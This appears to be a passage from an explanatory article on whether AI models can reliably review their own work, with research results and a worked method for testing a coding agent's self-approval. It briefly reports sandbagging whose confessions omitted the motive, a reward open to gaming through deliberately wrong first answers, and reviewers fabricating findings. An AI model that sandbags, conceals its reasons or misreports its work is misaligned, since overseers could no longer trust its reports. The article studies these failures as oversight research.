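Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, its confessions became more likely to list the violation as a failed objective instead of expressing uncertainty about whether it had happened. Results seemed to get worse in a test of sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). In most of those cases, the confession disclosed the wrong answers but omitted that the model had given them to avoid a stated consequence of scoring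 well.

Most of the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realize it had made a mistake. Training for honesty is unlikely to fix that, since a model that believes 5 × 16 is 96 can honestly report that its arithmetic is correct. The grader does not need to know whether the model complied, which makes the method easy to use widely, but the grader may share the model's mistake. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess honestly to what the form covers and leave out problems that nobody thought to include.

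### Whether another model could report the same things

Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model has the same weights as the model that did the original work, and can draw on the internal states from that work, including information it never wrote down. They do not know how much this helps, and would like to compare a model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's.

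Related experiments give conflicting evidence about whether models have special access to themselves. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to describe what patterns in the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B represent. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own states, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B and 74.1 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, scored 77.0, so a closely related model may have the same advantage.

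*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage when models predicted behavior instead of describing internal states. After training on the same examples, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examined tests in which a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the models that were supposedly introspecting. None of these experiments involved reviewing work, but they suggest that most of an author's useful knowledge is in the conversation and the reasoning, which another model could read if the developer could pass them on.

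### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Confession training rewards a model for reporting its faults, while other researchers have rewarded models for finding and fixing them. Older models did this badly. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve mathematics problems and then reconsider each answer. Before self-correction training, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

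Simply rewarding right answers did not help much, because the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it alone. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a bonus for progress. With *r*₁ and *r*₂ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second attempt earned

*r*₂ + *α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

If *α* is 2, the second attempt gets a reward of 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. This could train a model to give a wrong first answer so that it could correct it, but accuracy on the first attempt rose to 60.0%, and accuracy on the second was 64.4%.

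Training thus turned an 11.2-percentage-point loss in accuracy between attempts into a 4.4-point gain. Nearly all of this 15.6-point improvement came from leaving right answers alone. The model changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8% of problems before training and 1.4% afterwards, while the share of problems on which it fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. The trained model's corrections also helped more than additional first attempts. With 32 responses per problem, a majority vote over first attempts gained 7.4 points, and using half the responses for corrections gained 10.5.

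Kumar and colleagues also tried training the model on a fixed collection of errors. It got better at correcting errors from the collection but worse at correcting the ones it was now making, so it seems to need training on the mistakes it currently makes.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, rewarded three small models only for judging correctly whether their own answers to mathematics problems were right. They then tested how accurately the models judged solutions by a DeepSeek model:

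| Model | Before training | After training to solve problems | After training to judge its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to check answers. That fits the two smaller models, but the largest improved at checking almost as much from training to solve as from training to judge. Training to judge also made the models about as good at solving problems as training to solve did, and the largest used about a quarter as much text after training to judge as after training to solve. The table covers checks of another model's solutions, so it shows better checking in general but is not evidence that being the author helps.

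DeepSeekMath-V2, the proof-writing model rewarded for honest self-assessment, relied on a checker first trained on human experts' scores. A checker can give a bad proof the right score while reporting faults that do not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another grader to judge whether the reported faults were real, which raised the average quality score of the checker's reports from 0.85 to 0.96.

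For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and used the criticisms to write better proofs. It repeated this until a proof passed every check, or for at most 16 rounds. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues do not report results for the same search without self-checking, so it is unknown how much self-checking contributed.

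### Predicting what one's own code will do

All of these models learned to check themselves from outside information, such as an answer key or an expert's score. With code, a developer can get this information by running the program. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, used it to train models to predict what a program would print. The models first trained on step-by-step explanations of real program runs, then received a reward of +1 for each correct prediction and −1 for each incorrect one.

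CWM, an open-weight coding model, correctly predicted the output of its own solutions 57.7% of the time on one set of competition problems and 68.6% on another. After it was trained both to solve problems and to predict outputs, those rates rose to 80.2% and 86.5%. When models generated several solutions and submitted the one they predicted would pass the most example tests, they solved 2 to 8 percentage points more problems than with a single attempt.

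The researchers kept the author's intention out of the prediction step by giving the model only the code and an input. They withheld the output the problem required and the reasoning that had led to the code. After making its prediction, the model saw the predicted and required outputs together and decided whether to change the program. This gives the model less opportunity to read what it meant into the code, but the review still checks the program against the intended result.

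With up to nine rounds of repair, CWM's success on the first set rose from 57.8% to 63.2%. The repairs fixed 10.4% of all solutions and broke 5.0%. A version trained only to solve problems reached 60.8%, so the whole method added about 2 points. With feedback from running the code, success reached 65.3%. Without the training, the same procedure lowered success by 4.8 points for CWM and 10.6 for Qwen3-32B, because the models predicted outputs poorly and did not use the feedback.

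When trained only for prediction, CWM was correct on 86.1% of Qwen3-32B's outputs, close to its 85.0% and 88.6% on its own code, so these results give no sign that it is blind to errors in its own programs. The experiments used short competition programs, and even the trained models struggled with operations such as multiplying large numbers. Running the code remains the better check where it is safe and takes few resources.

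### Tests that share the author's mistake

A program's real output does not depend on what its author believes, but the author may still choose the wrong test. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) examined 249 wrong programs for finite element analysis, which calculates how a structure behaves by dividing it into small pieces. Agents had submitted these programs after running their own checks. In 73.1% of cases the tests did not cover enough situations, and in 70.3% the agents had relied on generic consistency checks, which a wrong program can pass. In 28.5%, the tests contained the same error as the code. Language models classified the cases, and a case could fall into several categories.

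Writing good code also did not guarantee good tests. The best coding model wrote correct programs in 87.1% of trials, but only 49.9% of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. Hamdi and colleagues then gave the coding and the testing to separate agents. This arrangement had an estimated 88.8% chance of succeeding in all of three attempts, while no single agent exceeded 78.8%. They call the experiment, which covered only 17 tasks, exploratory.

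In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found the same weakness in ordinary software. They gave ten coding agents 280 series of 20 requests. Each request came in a new conversation and built on the agent's earlier code. Agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance that the work contained an error. The researchers also asked models whether finished code was correct, without naming its author. The models were right 53% of the time, far below GPT-5's nearly perfect ranking of patches in the experiments on self-attribution bias.

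Cuadron and Gupta then used hidden tests to detect each failure and told the agent only that verification had failed. When the agent got one repair attempt after each message, the share of series that ended in working software rose from 51% to 59%. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their missed errors this way, and between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test. So they were already able to correct some errors and needed only to learn that there was one. However, the repairs also raised the share of series in which a previously passing test broke by 3 to 9 points. A developer can send such a message only with a reliable test that the agent did not write.

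### Fewer errors, but harder ones

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Yin Li found that a stronger model corrected a smaller share of its own errors than a weaker one. Each model attempted 500 school word problems and was then asked to check its work. A DeepSeek model solved 94.0% of the problems and corrected 5 of its 30 errors (16.7%), while GPT-3.5 solved 66.4% and corrected 45 of its 168 errors (26.8%). Li suggests that strong models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misunderstanding the question, whereas weak models make more slips in arithmetic.

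The difference between 16.7% and 26.8% could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals run from 6% to 35% for DeepSeek and from 20% to 34% for GPT-3.5. With up to three rounds of checking and solving again, the rates were 20.0% for DeepSeek and 67.9% for GPT-3.5, a gap too large to be due to chance. But Li tested only wrong answers, so a model that kept changing its answers could not lose any correct ones. If the answer key was wrong on a few problems, those would also make up a larger share of DeepSeek's 30 errors than of GPT-3.5's 168, and no review could have corrected them.

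The evidence that DeepSeek's errors were deeper is weaker still, because each model classified its own errors, and a model that misread a question may not be able to identify that mistake. Li reports that 44% of DeepSeek's errors were in setup, 33% in logic and 22% in calculation. Those percentages fit a total of nine errors (four, three and two) but cannot come from a total of 30.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Variation in Verification*, where they kept the reviewer the same and changed the author. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak author, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Qwen2.5-72B might be more accepting of Qwen3-32B's answers because the two models belong to related families, but nearly every reviewer showed the same pattern.

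The authors answered the same problems, and wrong answers to harder problems were not consistently harder to detect, so the difference came from the solutions. Weak authors often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Li's explanation is therefore probably right, although his data do not establish it.

Strong models can still detect some of their errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged each step of their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems. Their verdicts were right more often than the steps were, so they did better than a reviewer that approved every step. But if a growing share of the remaining errors come from a consistent misunderstanding, a better author will need outside evidence more often, even though it makes fewer mistakes.

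### Conditions for using the author's knowledge

The author can help most with faults it is aware of, such as a guess or a skipped instruction. It can do this only while the relevant conversation and reasoning are still in its context. In a fresh session with only the patch, the billing agent would know no more about the choice of time zone than any other reader.

The developer should also ask the agent for specific facts, such as which instructions it did not follow and what it had to assume, because someone can check the answers. Asking it to rate its patch in the same conversation risks self-attribution bias. If the agent reports that it guessed the time zone, the developer can ask the shop's owner which one is correct. If it reports no guesses, the developer has learned little about mistakes the agent did not notice.

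The author's intention is most useful when it is compared with an independent result. Before anyone runs the billing program, the agent could write down what an invoice for a purchase late on January 31 should contain. The developer can then check with the shop that this expected invoice is correct, run the program, and compare its invoice with the expected one.

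## How to test a self-review before relying on it

A developer can test how reliable a model's approval is by having the model review work whose faults are already known. Suppose a company wants to merge its coding agent's patches without human review whenever the agent approves them. The figures for this company are invented.

### Start from the decision

The company should first decide how many bad patches it can tolerate. Say it wants at most 3% of merged patches to be flawed. The rates used for verifier gain (the sound share *a*, and the approval rates *t* for sound patches and *f* for flawed ones) also give the share of flawed patches among those approved:

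flawed share of approved patches = (1 − *a*)*f* ÷ (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

If 10% of the agent's patches are flawed, 1,000 patches contain 900 sound ones and 100 flawed ones. The table is based on the assumption that each reviewer approves 95% of the sound patches and that about 90% of them pass two reviewers.

| Review | Sound patches approved | Flawed patches approved | Flawed share of approved patches |
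|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| One reviewer, approves 40% of flawed patches | 855 | 40 | 4.5% |
| One reviewer, approves 70% of flawed patches | 855 | 70 | 7.6% |
| Two reviewers, misses independent | 810 | 16 | 1.9% |
| Two reviewers, misses correlated | 810 | 30 | 3.6% |

A single reviewer that approves 40 of the 100 flawed patches cuts the flawed share by more than half but misses the target. To meet the target alone, a reviewer could approve at most 26.

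Adding a second reviewer may be enough. If each approves 40% of flawed patches and their misses are unrelated, 16% will pass both. If the second tends to miss what the first missed, perhaps 30% will pass both, and the company again falls short. The company can find out which is true only by having both reviewers check the same patches. The second reviewer also raises the number of sound patches held back from 45 to 90.

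The share of approved patches that are flawed depends on how many patches were flawed to begin with. If 30% were flawed, about 15% of those the better single reviewer approved would be flawed. The company should estimate the flawed share from a random sample of ordinary patches, and redo the calculation if the agent moves on to harder work.

### Collect work with known faults

The best test material is the agent's own past output. The company can find out which patches are flawed by running tests the agent did not write, asking engineers to inspect the code, and looking through later bug reports. It should not rely mainly on faults the self-review caught, because those would make the review look better than it is.

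Finding real faults takes a lot of work. *Hard2Verify* required over 500 hours of human labor to label 1,860 steps in 200 mathematical solutions. If 10% of patches are flawed, the company has to examine about 1,000 to find 100 flawed ones.

Planting errors takes less work. The company can copy a sound patch, change one line to introduce an error, and use the original to measure false alarms. The errors should be as subtle as real mistakes. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) has good examples from scientific papers, such as changing a 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5-fold in one place while leaving 2.25 in the results.

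Success on planted errors may not carry over to real ones. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, used language models to insert 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 papers on AI. Their review system found over 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims, counting an error as found if any of four reviews reported it. When they tried the system on papers withdrawn because of real errors, it identified the stated error in 16% of them, or 26% if a similar criticism also counted.

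The comparison is imperfect because most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, and some withdrawal notices were vague. But the gap is large enough that the company should use real faults to estimate *f*, and planted errors mainly to compare ways of arranging the review.

### Vary four things separately

The test should cross four factors:

- the origin of the error (the agent's own or planted)
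- the placement of the patch (in the reviewer's own turn or in a user message)
- the reviewer (the same model or a different one)
- the original request (shown or withheld)

Each patch already has one origin, so the other three factors give eight versions of the review for each patch.

For the own-turn version, the company can build a short transcript with the request in a user message, the patch as the model's reply, and a new user message asking for a review. For the other version, it can put the request, the patch and the same question into one user message in a fresh session. To withhold the request, it can replace it with the same neutral line in both versions. Chen and colleagues used a checksum to confirm that the wrong claim was identical under every label, and the company can use one to confirm that each patch is identical in both versions.

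Everything else should stay the same, including the wording of the question. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models often rejected correct code even with a minimal prompt, and more elaborate prompts made this much worse. The company should therefore test the prompt it plans to use.

The test must also have the same model review its draft in a fresh session. Otherwise, the effect of having written the draft can't be separated from differences in how strict the reviewers are. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) had models write drafts that broke a simple rule, such as using only capital letters. A program confirmed that a proposed edit fixed the problem. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the original conversation, and a model from another family did so in a new one.

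Authors rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the other models rejected 20.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the gap varied widely between authors. Llama 3.3 70B's rejection rate for edits to its own drafts was 28 percentage points lower than the other models' rate. All four authors rejected between 14% and 18% of edits, while the comparison reviewers' rates ranged from 9% to 44%. Llama therefore seemed open to correction mostly because it was compared with strict reviewers.

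A small pilot can reveal other problems. In their first pilot, Guey and Bougault showed models several similar edits for each draft, and the models explained about half their rejections by saying that another edit had already solved the problem. Acceptance was about 44% in that pilot and 84% in the next, which showed one edit at a time.

### Give each arrangement the same resources

Two reviews will usually find more errors than one, whichever models do them. To decide whether to add a different model, the company should compare one review from each model with two from the agent's model, and with two from the other model. It should combine each pair by the same rule, such as rejecting a patch if either review flags an error.

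Reviews that use the same number of calls can still differ in cost if one reviewer reasons for much longer, so the company should record tokens and prices from the start. Song matched calls when he compared pairs of reviews but recorded token counts for only some of the reviewers, so his results do not show which pair finds more errors for the same cost. Extra reviewers may also add little. In Song's first run, adding a third model to the mixed pair increased the detection rate for planted errors by only 1.3 percentage points.

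### Score wrong acceptances and false alarms separately

A combined score can hide how often a model accepts incorrect work, which is the mistake that matters. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones, while Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller model, accepted 251 invalid proofs and rejected 17 valid ones. The smaller model made about 29% more errors in total (268 versus 207) but accepted more than twice as many invalid proofs.

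Accuracy averaged over sound and flawed work has the same weakness. GPT-4.1 scored 56% on this measure in *Hard2Verify*, slightly better than guessing. That result and its F1-style score together imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and 86% of wrong ones.

The company should also check whether a reviewer that finds more errors is just flagging more answers, whether or not they contain errors. Song checked for this in an older public dataset of 900 model answers, 649 of them with errors. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by a different model raised the share of errors found in GPT-4's answers and lowered it in Llama 2's. False alarms also rose for GPT-4 and fell for Llama 2, which suggests that the change mainly affected how readily the pair flagged answers.

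If a program or another model does the scoring, a person needs to check a sample of the scores. Teo and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to decide whether a review had identified the contradiction planted in a paper. o3 almost never gave credit when the paper had no planted contradiction, but it recognized only 86.8% of the cases where their system had found one. With that scorer, a reviewer that found 70% of errors would appear to find 61%.

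An even bigger problem is a scorer that treats the arrangements differently, for example because one reviewer writes in another language. The person checking should therefore read both credited and uncredited findings from every arrangement, without knowing which arrangement produced each one. They should also read the defects reported in supposedly sound patches, since some will be real.

Some findings may refer to text that does not exist. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find planted errors in academic papers, given one at a time or in batches. In large batches, it reported absurd phrases such as "telepathic squirrel" that were in none of the papers. The company can avoid much of this by submitting one patch at a time and having a program confirm that each quoted line is in the patch.

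### How many patches the test needs

When two arrangements review the same patches, only the patches on which they disagree can show which is better. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for such paired results. It can be rewritten as

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *δ*²) ÷ *δ*²

Here *n* is the number of flawed patches needed, *d* is the share on which the two arrangements disagree, and *δ* is the difference in wrong acceptance that the company wants to detect. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists.

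If the arrangements disagree on 25% of flawed patches, the company needs about 40 flawed patches to detect a difference of 20 percentage points, 190 for 10 points and 780 for 5 points. With 190 real faults, 190 planted ones and the 190 sound originals, testing all eight versions takes 4,560 reviews. If that is too many, the company could begin by testing placement alone, which takes 1,140.

A test on thirty pieces of work can detect only a large difference. If the two arrangements disagree 25% of the time, they will differ on only seven or eight pieces. Suppose they differ on eight, and the fresh session is right on seven. That is a 20-point advantage in accuracy, but a split at least that uneven would occur 7% of the time if the two were equally good.

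Song's five errors per artifact provide more data, but errors in the same artifact are not independent. His 95% confidence interval for the advantage of a mixed pair over two Claude reviews ran from 7 to 22 points. That width implies the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more on that measure. Guey and Bougault, with 85 drafts, could not rule out effects smaller than about 13 points.

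Kotawala allows for several errors in one artifact by dividing the total number of errors by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of errors per artifact and *r* measures how similar the results within an artifact are. If *r* were 0.2, a value made up for this example, Song's 150 errors would count as about 83 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that ignoring such groups made the margin of error on one reading test a third of the correct size.

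Repeating each review also helps, because a model's answers vary. In three runs of the same fresh-session review, Claude Opus 4.6 found 56, 37 and 29 of Song's 150 errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this kind of variation typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. In Miller's 198-question example, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The company should average the repeats for each patch, not count them as extra patches.

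The estimate of *f* has a margin of error. If the reviewer approves 40 of 100 flawed patches, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 31% to 50%. By the company's calculation, 3.5% to 5.5% of approved patches would be flawed, so the test is large enough to show that this reviewer misses the 3% target. A reviewer that approved none of 30 flawed patches could still have a true rate of nearly 10%.

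### What the results point to

Two more tests make the causes easier to distinguish. One is to keep the original conversation and repeat the whole patch, not just the faulty line, in a new user message. The other is to ask the author model, in a separate conversation, about the disputed point, such as what a certain function returns for an empty list.

| Result | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
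| More wrong acceptances in the own turn than in a user message, for real and planted errors | Leniency towards the own turn | Review in a fresh session |
| The same gap, but only for the model's own errors | Leniency that depends on familiar text | Review in a fresh session, and measure *f* on real errors |
| Errors missed even when the patch is repeated in a user message, but caught in a fresh session | Reading by intention | Review in a fresh session with the request but without the rest of the conversation |
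| Each model misses more errors in its own work than in the other's, but answers correctly when asked about the point | Liking for familiar text | Use a different model of similar ability |
| The author misses the error and also answers wrongly when asked about the point | Ignorance | Use a reviewer that knows the point, a reference source or a test |
| One model finds more errors in everyone's work | Better reviewing ability | Use that model for all reviews |
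| Every reviewer misses the same errors | Shared errors, or faults that reading cannot reveal | Run the code or get facts from outside |
| Fewer wrong acceptances when the reviewer sees the request | Missing information | Include the request |
| Fewer wrong acceptances but more false alarms | Possibly just a stricter reviewer | Compare the arrangements at the same false-alarm rate |

The problem may have several causes, so a change may remove only part of it. The company should also test the arrangement it chooses on new patches, because the best of eight versions will usually be ahead partly by luck. This test should use the full conversation if the reviewer will see it in practice, and should be repeated whenever the model or the review prompt changes.

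### Common faults

Testing a model's self-review only on other authors' work can hide the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured. Public benchmarks usually have this fault because they consist of fixed answers that the model did not write. A developer can still use a benchmark's problems by having the model solve them and then review its own solutions.

An easy mistake is to change the session and the information together, by giving the work to a fresh-session reviewer without the request. The first version of Song's paper on cross-model review incorrectly labeled a reviewer as having full information when it saw only the finished work.

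**Comparing one review with two.** The same problem can arise when researchers pool repeated runs. In a test on 12 news articles, Song found that GPT-5.4 identified 76.7% of the known errors, and GPT-5.4 and Claude together identified 86.0%. But the combined figure came from six pooled reviews of each article and the GPT-5.4 figure from three, so he does not consider the comparison fair.

A test that plants only easy errors can make a self-review look more reliable than it is. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.5 found 80% of one type of planted error and only 22% of another. Song found that fresh-session reviews caught 48% of factual errors but only 13% of errors about how the work would function in practice. If an agent's patches mostly fail because of conditions on the company's servers, a test full of wrong dates and misnamed products will greatly overstate how far the agent's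 approval can be trusted.
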